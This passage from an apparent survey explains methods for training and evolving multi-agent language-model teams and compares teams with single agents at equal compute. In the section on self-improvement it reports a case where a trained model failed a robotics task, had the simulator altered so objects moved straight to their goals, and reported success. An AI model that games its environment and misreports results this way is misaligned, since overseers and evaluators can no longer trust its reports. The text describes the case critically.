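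Teams trained with AT-GRPO also kept improving as they grew. Zhao and colleagues tested this on AIME 2024 with a different kind of team, in which a judge combines the work of several reasoning agents and several agents that run code. As they added agents, the team's score rose steadily from 18.2% to 47.7% with AT-GRPO, while with ordinary GRPO it levelled off at 34.1% with seven agents. The two-agent teams in the main experiment scored higher, at 50.0% with a shared model and 57.0% with one model per role, but they were organised differently.

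### A separate baseline for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from another mismatch, which is that agents in a team don't all take part in the same runs. Suppose the booking team tries to fix a bug ten times and succeeds nine times, so the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A diagnosis agent joins only when the first patch fails, which happens in two of the attempts, and one of those two succeeds. Measured against all ten attempts, its success scores (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = +0.33 and its failure scores (0 − 0.9)/0.3 = −3. Training then pushes the agent strongly away from what it wrote in the failed run and only weakly towards what it wrote in the successful one.

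Feng and colleagues show that the size of agent k's updates grows with

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole team and μₖ and σₖ are those for the runs in which agent k was active. For the diagnosis agent this is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. Their remedy is to use the agent's own figures:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ)/σₖ.

The ratio becomes 1, and the diagnosis agent's two advantages become +1 and −1. Unlike AT-GRPO, this method still compares outputs with different prompts, but it needs only the final result of each run.

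Feng and colleagues tested the method on a solver-verifier pair that does mathematics and on a three-agent team that answers questions by searching. The table gives average scores with the larger model in each case.

| | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one shared model | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, one model per agent | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
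| Search, one shared model | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Search, one model per agent | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the run that scored 28.0%, the team of agents learned never to call its search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to oversized updates that disrupted training. Giving each agent a separate baseline prevented the problem. Most of the benefit came from using each agent's own standard deviation, which raised the score to 42.9% by itself.

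The average gains in the paper's abstract, 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search, are relative. In points they are about 3.2 and 5.3, and three quarters of the search gain comes from repairing that one failed run. In the other search settings, the method added 1.0 to 2.4 points. So the evidence that it prevents collapses is stronger than the evidence that it improves a team training normally.

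The method also gives every agent in a successful run the same reward R, regardless of what each contributed, and Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they haven't solved. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) avoids comparison groups by going back to a PPO-style method, which makes it easier to give each role its own reward.

### Training the designer along with its team

In all these experiments, people chose the roles and the order of work. FlowSteer instead trains a model to design the workflow but keeps the agents that carry it out frozen, so the designer can only arrange what they can already do. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains both a designer and an executor. The designer reads the task and writes a short Python program that defines the agents, their prompts, their tools and the order in which they work. The executor then acts as all the agents in that program. In the main experiments,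 one model with different prompts serves as both designer and executor.

A run can fail because of the design or its execution. To separate these causes, the system writes M designs for each task and runs each one N times. A design's reward is the average reward of its N runs, and its advantage comes from comparing that average with those of the other designs. A run's advantage comes from comparing its reward with those of all M × N runs.

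Suppose two designs for the leap-year bug are each run twice. Design 1, which has a tester, succeeds both times, while Design 2, which has no tester, succeeds once.

| | Rewards | Design's average | Design's advantage | Runs' advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | +1 | +0.58, +0.58 |
| Design 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.58, −1.73 |

The designs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives +1 and −1. The four runs also average 0.75, but their standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets 0.25/0.43 = +0.58 and the failure gets −0.75/0.43 = −1.73. (This assumes that every run has the same number of agents and ignores a small reward for correct formatting.)

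The designer gets a clean signal, since both designs answered the same prompt and averaging removes some of the luck. The executor's signal is less clean, because its run may have failed only because the design had no tester, yet it still receives the full −1.73. Its runs are compared across different designs, and therefore different prompts, which is the practice that Zhao and colleagues blame for GRPO's failures in teams. MetaAgent-X argues that the larger group makes the signal more stable. Within a run, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent that contributes little can still be rewarded for the others' work.

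The model first learns by imitating 3,000 designs and 8,000 executions that led a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to correct answers. Reinforcement learning then uses four designs per task and four runs of each design. The table shows average scores for Qwen3 8B on three coding and three mathematics benchmarks.

| | Coding | Mathematics | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 22.9% | 31.4% | 27.16% |
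| Single agent, GRPO | 24.9% | 33.3% | 29.10% |
| ADAS workflow | 19.7% | 21.0% | 20.35% |
| AFlow workflow | 23.9% | 24.3% | 24.10% |
| MaAS | 23.1% | 41.3% | 32.22% |
| MetaAgent-X, imitation only | 27.0% | 37.3% | 32.17% |
| MetaAgent-X, fully trained | 32.0% | 44.8% | 38.33% |

The workflows found by search did worse than an untrained single agent, AFlow by 3.06 points and ADAS by 6.81. This is partly because the developers mostly used the workflows that the two projects had published, and an earlier section showed that a design found with one model may not suit another. AFlow's whole deficit comes from OlympiadBench, where it scored 35.3% against the single agent's 55.0%.

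Joint training accounts for only part of MetaAgent-X's 9-point lead over the trained single agent. MetaAgent-X gained 11 points over the untrained model, but 5 of those came from imitating DeepSeek-V3.2, which the trained single agent apparently did not do. Reinforcement learning then added about 6 points. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, MetaAgent-X led the trained single agent by 5 points but trailed it on CodeContests, 14.2% to 18.6%.

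The comparison doesn't include a fixed team trained in the same way, which would be a better test of whether learning to design teams is worthwhile. However, Zhao and colleagues used the same model and the same six benchmarks, and their single-agent scores match those in *MetaAgent-X* almost exactly. Their trained two-agent teams averaged 39.4% with a shared model and 41.9% with separate ones, while the untrained team averaged 35.5%. On these figures, a sensible fixed team, trained well, did at least as well as one that a trained designer had written for the task, though this is only a rough comparison because the training data, tools and team layouts differ.

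The designer learned to choose between structures. At the start of training, it had several agents solve the problem in parallel and a judge pick the answer in 51% of cases on AIME 2025. After training, it did this in 11% of cases and used a solver and a critic in 73%. For the easier programming tasks in APPS, it used a single agent more than half the time. The developers also examined the AIME problems that the model could solve only after reinforcement learning. In half of them, it executed the same structure better, and in the other half it had switched to a simpler one. This analysis covers only a handful of problems, since the score rose from 20.0% to 33.3% on a set of 30.

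### Training one role at a time

The designer and executor must each adapt to the other as it changes. A design that suits the executor now may be needlessly elaborate after the executor has trained further. MetaAgent-X therefore alternates between them. For 30 training steps only the executor's outputs update the model, and for the next 30 only the designer's do. MetaAgent-X compares this schedule with three others on Qwen3 8B.

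| Training after imitation | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 37.3% |
| Both roles at once | 25.2% | 36.7% |
| Designer only | 27.5% | 38.6% |
| Executor only | 30.7% | 39.6% |
| Alternating stages | 32.0% | 44.8% |

Training both roles at once worked well at first but then collapsed, with the model repeating meaningless text until it reached the length limit. The model ended up performing slightly worse than when it started. Training the executor alone produced most of the gain on coding but soon levelled off, and training the designer alone did little. When training alternated between the two roles, the reward rose sharply during the executor's stages and stayed roughly level during the designer's. The designer's stages evidently still matter, since the executor gained much more on mathematics with them than without them.

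The length of the stages also matters. Switching roles after every step made training collapse at around 150 steps, while stages of 10 or 30 steps were much more stable, and 30 gave the best result. Both roles share one set of weights, and the schedule keeps the two kinds of update from changing those weights at the same time. Neither role stays fixed, however, because training the executor also changes the designer somewhat.

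Running each design several times also seemed to help. Four designs with four runs each scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 33.3% and 30.0% for eight designs run once each. But the first setup used 16 runs per task and the second only 8, so some of the difference may come from the extra data.

It remains unclear whether roles should share a model. In *MetaAgent-X*, sharing solved about two more problems on each AIME set. Feng and colleagues got better mathematics results from sharing with the 8B model, but from separate models with the 4B model. Zhao and colleagues found separate models better for programming, where writing code and writing tests are different jobs. With the 1.7B model on OlympiadBench, where both roles mostly reason, sharing scored 39.6% and separate models scored 35.2%.

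### Roles with different goals

A designer and its executors succeed or fail together, but other systems give the roles partly conflicting goals. For example, an attacker and a defender can train against each other for safety, which a later section covers. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines conflict with cooperation. One model acts as a proposer that writes questions, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores both. The method doesn't give any role the correct answers, so it can cover subjects in which a program can't check the result.

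The proposer's reward is

(quality + difficulty + format) / 3.

Quality is the judge's score for the question, difficulty is 1 minus the solver's average score on it, and format is 1 if the question is properly marked up. The solver's reward is the average of the judge's score for its answer and its format score. The judge's reward depends only on format, so it isn't directly rewarded for judging correctly.

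The conflict between proposer and solver keeps the questions hard, and the judge's quality score is meant to keep them fair. The quality score isn't quite enough by itself, because an unsolvable question can still earn more than a clear one that the solver always gets right. The clear question earns (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, while the unsolvable one might get 0.2 for quality but full marks for difficulty, and so earn (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.73. The system therefore also filters out any question with a quality score below 0.7 from the pool that the solver practises on.

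Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and tested it on 22 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge.

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33% |
| Fine-tuned on 967 questions with answers | 53.87% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 16 starting questions written by the model | 58.51% |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 starting questions without answers | 59.87% |
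| The same, without the quality filter | 56.15% |

In the best version, the proposer based half of its questions on existing ones and invented the rest. The 4.5-point gain required no answer key, whereas fine-tuning on the same questions with their answers made the model slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the set was too small and too varied for fine-tuning. Most of the gain disappeared without the filter.

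Chen and colleagues also switched off training for one role at a time. The average score fell by 2.08 points when the solver wasn't trained, 1.97 when the proposer wasn't and 2.63 when the judge wasn't. With solver training off, the model still scored about 2.5 points higher than the untrained model. All three roles share the same weights, so practice at writing and judging questions also makes the model better at answering them. That makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from pressure between the roles and how much from one model getting three kinds of practice.

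## Teaching one model what a team has learned

In Multi-Agent Evolve, the roles share weights, so each benefits from the others' practice. Developers can use this effect deliberately by having copies of a model work as a team, recording the team's best work, and fine-tuning the model on those records. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output of another model or, here, of a whole team. One reason to do this is to save computation, since a team of five runs five agents on every task, while a distilled model needs the team only during training. If copies of the improved model then form the next team, the process becomes a cycle that improves the model's weights and the team's structure in turn.

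### Distilling a team once

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates. Five copies of a large model answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Luo and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and gave priority to cases in which an agent began with a mistake and corrected it after criticism. They then trained smaller models in three ways:

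- The first method is fine-tuning on the reasoning and the answer.
- The second is fine-tuning on up to three different correct solutions to the same problem.
- The third is GRPO, with rewards from a separate model that has learned to judge each step of the reasoning.

Only the third method helped consistently. On average, distillation raised a single agent's performance by 4.8%, slightly less than the debate itself did. The gains averaged 4–6% on the kinds of question the models had trained on and 1–3% on other kinds. They were smallest on medical questions, which depend more on knowing facts. *IMAGINE* (2025) uses a similar method, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a team's output and then training it further with GRPO.

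### One cycle of the method of Lee and colleagues

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), students form a team to teach the next student, which they never do in *AgentArk*. The method is abbreviated MASS, but it is different from Multi-Agent System Search, which has the same abbreviation. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and rewrites the workflows. The tasks are small research projects, such as building and testing a trading strategy and writing a report on it, so there is no answer key.

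A workflow here is text placed after the task in the prompt. It lists the subagents and gives each one a role, instructions and an output contract specifying what it must return to the orchestrator. It also sets the order in which the orchestrator calls them. For the booking team, the tester's contract might require every failing pair of dates, the expected and actual number of nights, and the command that reproduces the failure. One of the finance workflows has seven agents, including an auditor that checks, among other things, that the training period ends before the test period begins.

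A full cycle has seven steps.

1. The model reads the last workflow, the best one so far and all earlier feedback, then proposes a new workflow. Its instructions put more emphasis on the contracts and the order of calls than on the roles.
2. Copies of the model carry out the task under that workflow and leave a folder of code, results and a report.
3. The model compares this folder with the one from the best workflow so far. If it prefers the new one, the new workflow becomes the best. Either way, its explanation joins the feedback. These three steps repeat about ten times for each task.
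4. The team does the task 18 times under the best workflow.
5. The model compares the 18 results in pairs, and a program turns its verdicts into a ranking. The top 15 trajectories go into the training set and the next one into a validation set.
6. Fine-tuning on the training set produces a new model.
7. The new model takes over all the roles, and the search for workflows starts again.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each result i a strength sᵢ. The chance that the judge prefers result i to result j is then

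sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A result of strength 3 should beat a result of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The program looks for the strengths that best fit the verdicts, so beating a strong result counts for more than beating a weak one.

Before the sixth step, Lee and colleagues delete the workflow and the rules for running a team from the orchestrator's opening prompt, leaving only the task. They keep the orchestrator's messages to its subagents. In the edited record, the orchestrator receives a bug report and briefs a programmer and a tester, apparently on its own initiative. A model that learns to imitate this should organise a team without instructions. If the workflow stayed in the prompt, the model would mostly learn to follow instructions that it won't have later.

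This method combines the two kinds of evolution. The search favours workflows that suit the current model, those workflows shape the model's training data, and the next search has to find workflows that suit the changed model. G and the agents therefore influence each other's evolution, although all the agents share one set of weights.

The search is noisy because it runs each proposed workflow only once. In one case, the same workflow ran twice on the same task. The first run won all six verdicts from outside judges against the base model working without a workflow. The second got stuck checking the same log file and lost all six. The search can therefore rank a workflow best, or pass over it, because of luck in a single run.

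### Results after two cycles

GPT-5.5 wrote twelve tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. Lee and colleagues set aside three for testing and dropped another because the search found no workflow that beat its reference. The other eight supplied 119 trajectories for the first cycle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the final results, each giving three verdicts on every pair, and training never used these verdicts.

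On the three test tasks, the model won 53.9% of verdicts against the base model after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The first figure is barely better than an even split, and it averages a win in robotics (68.3%) with losses in finance (48.3%) and pharmacy (45.0%).

None of the models received a workflow in these tests. The base model used subagents in 1 of 110 runs, the once-trained model in 48 and the twice-trained model in 87. The base model could already use subagents, and did so in every run when a general instruction required it to form a team. Training made it use them more often without that instruction. When the base and once-trained models both received the instruction, the once-trained model's win rate over eleven tasks fell from 62.4% to 53.5%. Much of the gain from the first cycle therefore came from using a team without being told to. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model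 on the teams that formed under the general instruction, so it remains unclear how much the search for workflows added.

They also tested the models on six public benchmarks, again without workflows. The first four in the table involve research or data analysis, and the last two involve coding and other command-line work.

| Benchmark | Base model | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
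| MLR-Bench, score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, share of checklist met | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| DSBench, normalised score | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks passed | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks passed | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The paper's main result is that the twice-trained model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as high per output token as the base model on the four research benchmarks. That ratio reflects both higher scores and shorter outputs. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain there must come from using fewer tokens. The two coding scores fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points, which is close to the variation between repeated trials. The training evidently didn't help with coding and may have slightly hurt it.

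The gains on MLR-Bench and AstaBench, which both score a missing report as zero, came from finishing more often. On MLR-Bench, delivered papers rose from 31 to 50 out of 60, while their average score fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, delivered reports rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, while their average score fell from 10.5% to 8.8%. These averages cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that quality declined, but they don't suggest that it improved either. No model used a subagent in any MLR-Bench run, so the habit of forming teams can't explain the higher score there.

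### Learning from a team's records or a single agent's

The most relevant experiment for comparing the two kinds of evolution tests whether a model learns more from a team's trajectories than from a single agent's. Lee and colleagues trained several students from the same base model and tested them on five tasks. The table's win rates are against the base model, and its token counts cover the text each student learned to reproduce, including repeats.

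| Training data | Tokens | All five tasks | The one new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 single-agent runs | 1.8 million | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| 17 team runs | 3.6 million | 56.0% | 39.0% |
| 78 single-agent runs | 9.1 million | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 290 single-agent runs | 42.0 million | 64.0% | not reported |
| 119 team runs | 28.8 million | 68.3% | 48.3% |

The model trained on 119 team runs scored 4.3 points higher than the model trained on 290 single-agent runs, although the latter trained on more than 1.4 times as many tokens. However, both models had trained on four of the five tasks used in this comparison. On the new task, the model trained on 119 team runs did no better than a model trained on 78 single-agent runs, and both scored slightly lower than the base model. The team runs also covered eight training tasks, while the single-agent runs covered four, and the program drew examples from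 the team runs differently.

The two students with 17 runs each are a fairer comparison, since they trained on the same four tasks under the same sampling rule. The team's student scored 12 points higher overall but only 2.3 points higher on the new task. It also trained on twice as many tokens. Lee and colleagues estimate from the other single-agent results that an equal number of tokens would have narrowed the overall gap to about 8 points.

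They suggest that a team's records are easier to learn from because they break up the problem. The orchestrator's part shows how to turn a task into assignments, and a subagent's part shows how to turn one assignment into code. But outside judges also preferred the team runs' results to those of single-agent runs in 85.1% of verdicts, so the students may have just had better examples. The team runs also produced about 2.4 times as much text. The token counts in the table leave out the tokens used to produce the runs and search for workflows, so they don't show that learning from a team takes fewer tokens overall.

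### Whether the model became better at improving itself

A model that improves twice hasn't necessarily become better at improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* therefore separates three requirements: improving on tasks, keeping old abilities, and getting better at producing the next update. The small losses on coding are relevant to whether the model keeps its old abilities.

For the second, Lee and colleagues had the base model carry out workflows from two searches, one run by the base model and one by the once-trained model. The once-trained model's workflows won 64% of verdicts. Because the same model carried out both sets, the difference must come from the workflows. This is good evidence that the search improved, but it can't show whether the model got better at proposing workflows, testing them or choosing between them.

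The model's accuracy as a judge also rose, from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it never trained on judging. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and those judges can be wrong. In one robotics run, the trained model's simulated robot failed to push an object and pull a lever. The model then had the simulator changed so that objects moved straight to their goals, and reported success. Five of the six outside verdicts still favoured that run over the base model's. A model that agrees more closely with such judges may be learning their blind spots along with their good judgement. (A later section covers the gaming of evaluators.)

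The twice-trained model won 60.8% of verdicts against the once-trained one, compared with 53.9% in the first cycle. This is weak evidence that gains accelerate, because it comes from one sequence of two cycles and three test tasks, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that later cycles will keep improving. The evidence for a gain on MLR-Bench also depends on the statistical test. A test on the averages of five repeated trials gives a p-value of 0.005, while a test of how many of the twelve tasks improved gives 0.23. The first result suggests that the model does better on these twelve tasks, but the second gives little reason to expect a consistent gain across research tasks in general.

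### Keeping several specialised models

Repeatedly fine-tuning one model on its team's output can make its answers more and more alike. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by training each team member separately. Their experiments used models from 2024 and earlier.

Three generator models and three critic models start as copies of the same model. The generators answer a question, and the critics then revise the answers after reading summaries of what the others wrote. The method treats the majority's final answer as correct, so it needs no answer key, but a mistake that most of the team shares becomes training data. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the majority. Each critic trains on its own revision records that end in the majority's answer, including some that began with a wrong one, so it learns both to correct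 mistakes and to leave good answers alone. Because no two models train on the same data, they gradually develop different ways of solving problems.

After one round on competition mathematics, a team of separate models built on the small model Phi-3 scored 58.8%, and a team that used a single fine-tuned model for every role scored 56.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The separate models did better in later rounds, reaching 66.0% after five, while fine-tuning a single model stopped helping after the first round and then began to do harm. The separate models also kept giving varied answers, while the single model's answers became much more similar.

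Subramaniam and colleagues tried to keep the answers varied without training separate models. They made the single model's choice of words more random, and they gave each copy of one model a label such as "generator 1" or "critic 2", but neither method matched the separate models. With LLaMA-3, labelled copies scored 50.8%, about the same as an ordinary debate at 51.6%, while separately trained models scored 57.4%.

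Lee and colleagues train a single set of weights, so their method could run into the same problem. Their model was still improving on research tasks after its second cycle, perhaps because each cycle searches for new workflows. But two cycles may be too few to reveal a decline.

Developers who use separate models have to train, store and run every one of them. Subramaniam and colleagues needed between 120 and 240 gigabytes of graphics memory for their experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They suggest sharing some weights between the models or distilling the finished debate into one model. Sharing weights during training might bring back the similarity that training separate models avoids. Distilling after the last round would avoid that risk, because the models would stay separate while they learned from one another.

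## Comparing teams with single agents at equal cost

Distilling a team is worthwhile only if the team does better work than one agent could with the same resources. Many published comparisons don't show whether it does, because the winning team also used more computation. In the more careful comparisons, a single agent usually does as well or better, with a few large exceptions.

### What has to be equal

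Both sides need the same model and the same tools, since a stronger model or a handy program could otherwise explain the result. They also need the same amount of computation to divide into attempts. In an earlier example, the hotel's programmer alone fixed 20% of date bugs at $0.20 each, and the full team fixed 60% at $1.00 each. For $1.00 the programmer could make five attempts. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, and trusted tests can recognise a correct patch, the chance that at least one attempt works is

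1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%.

The team's lead of 40 points has become a deficit of 7.

Repeated attempts help less when an agent keeps failing in the same way. Suppose the programmer never fixes 60% of date bugs and fixes the other 40% half the time. One attempt still succeeds in 20% of cases, but five attempts now fix only 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 39% of the bugs, and the team still does better. Researchers can't calculate the result of repeated attempts from the success rate of one, so they have to run them. They also need a way to choose among the attempts. Tests can do this for patches. For questions with short answers, the usual method is self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen.

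Studies define "the same computation" in different ways. In a pilot run for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for giving each agent its own copy of the instructions, so Yang and Shi matched the number of tokens each side wrote. Other studies match only reasoning tokens or the number of steps, or compare costs in dollars afterwards.

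The cost of an evolved system also includes the search or training that produced it, spread over the tasks that follow. A fair test would let the single agent spend the same amount on improving itself.

### The largest controlled comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents work in parallel and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The centralised team has an orchestrator, while agents in the decentralised team debate with one another. The hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message one another directly. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and the single agents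 and teams had the same maximum number of steps and a similar average number of reasoning tokens.

The table gives average scores for the single agent and the relative change for the best and worst team on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
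| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The score on financial analysis rose 28 points, from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team. The score on planning fell 40 points, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so the choice of task and team structure mattered far more than whether a team was used.

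Kim and colleagues looked for the reasons in the logs. A financial question splits easily into parts. One agent could read the news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent took these topics one after another and covered each thinly. PlanCraft, which is set in Minecraft, has tasks such as making a wall from stone blocks. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work. Because the budget was fixed, the agents' messages also left fewer tokens for planning.

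The study also suggests that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent too little to manage them. Workbench is some evidence against this as a general rule, since it had the most tools of the six benchmarks (16) and the decentralised team still gained slightly.

Token use was less equal than the budgets suggest. Centralised teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate, 46.3% and 46.6%, but the teams had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. This extra computation makes the losses more striking, and it may account for some of the gain on financial analysis.

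### What "17 times the errors" means

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, made from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%.

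The proposed explanation is that an orchestrator checks each agent's output before using it and agents in a debate challenge one another, while an independent team passes every mistake straight into its answer. This fits the error rates, as agents left out an established fact in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But an independent team that took a vote would also have some protection, so these results don't apply to every team whose agents work separately. Error amplification had no detectable effect on performance once the analysis controlled for the other coordination measures.

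### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. Two of its terms determine whether more agents help. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P.

The formula predicts that adding agents has no effect at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%. It predicts that more agents help below that score and hurt above it. The proposed explanation is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

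The idea is plausible, but the exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. In a separate check, the rule was right for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, each pairing had only 20 tasks, and the revised regression includes the same results.

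Comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score can also mislead, because the gain is calculated by subtracting that score. If a single agent that normally solves 45% of tasks solves 55% by luck, the team's measured gain falls by 10 points, though the team has not changed. High single-agent scores will therefore tend to go with small gains even if skill has no effect on the value of teamwork. Yang and Shi proved this for their own test and avoided the problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks.

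The formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in scores not used to fit it. Yet it picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on model capability alone. This is possible because inaccurate score predictions can still rank the structures correctly. If the formula predicts 30% for a single agent and 50% for a team, and the real scores are 50% and 70%, both predictions are 20 points too low, but the team is still correctly ranked first.

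The 87% covers only predictions on benchmarks already in the data, because the held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The formula predicted scores poorly on a benchmark that was missing from its data. It may help someone who wants to run a new model on a familiar kind of task, but there is little evidence that it would help with an unfamiliar one. The measures of coordination added very little to the fit. A formula with only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360.

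### Agents that serve customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent works without a user. Yang and Shi tested the threshold on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and reveals information gradually. In the phone company's tasks, the customer also has to operate the phone. The team had an orchestrator that planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent that read and changed records, and an advisor on company policy. Its token limit per conversation was 5.0 to 6.3 times the single agent's median token use, depending on the model and the company.

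Thirteen pairings of a model with a type of company passed the checks for technical faults. The team did worse in twelve and tied in one, with an average loss of 28 points over the twelve pairings in the main analysis. Only two pairings had a single-agent score clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts that a team should help. The team lost in both:

| Phone company tasks | Single agent | Team | Team without a token limit |
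|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | 10 points behind |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | Level, with 5.5 times the tokens |

The 45% rule was right in ten of the twelve clear cases, but always using a single agent would have been right in all twelve. The test results varied too much between companies to show whether a team loses value as models improve.

About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The team also did not clearly reduce forbidden or unnecessary changes to records, which might have justified using it. It made such changes in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, a difference that could be chance. Conversations that failed because the agents never made a required change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team.

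To separate the effects of planning and dividing the work, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step. With Flash-Lite on the phone company's tasks, the single agent scored 36.0% and the team scored 12.0% under the same token limit. Planning and reviewing evidently did no harm when one agent did both.

But the team's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator those descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with that change. The results are therefore strong evidence against this particular team and weaker evidence against teams in customer service in general. With the benchmark's default simulated customer, the tie became a 10-point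 gain for the team.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied questions whose answers require several linked facts. They begin with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents make from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

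where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the hotel, C might be the tester's full log and M its summary for the reviewer. Anything that the reviewer can work out from the summary, an agent with the log could work out too, if only by writing the same summary first. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of what it sees, and Tran and Kiela point out that real models don't. A message can also save work without adding information. For example, a one-line diagnosis of a 10,000-line log adds nothing to what the log contains, but without it the programmer may not find the fault in time. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that use tools to gather different information, as in the financial tasks.

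Tran and Kiela set a limit on thinking tokens (the text a model writes before its answer) and divided that allowance among a team's agents. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. The sequential team passes its work along a chain, and the debating team has two agents that criticise each other's answers.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
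|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for a team or a single agent to reason usefully. The single agent's advantage over the debating team peaked at 3 points and then almost disappeared, but its advantage over the sequential team lasted. The results are therefore stronger evidence against passing work down a chain than against debate.

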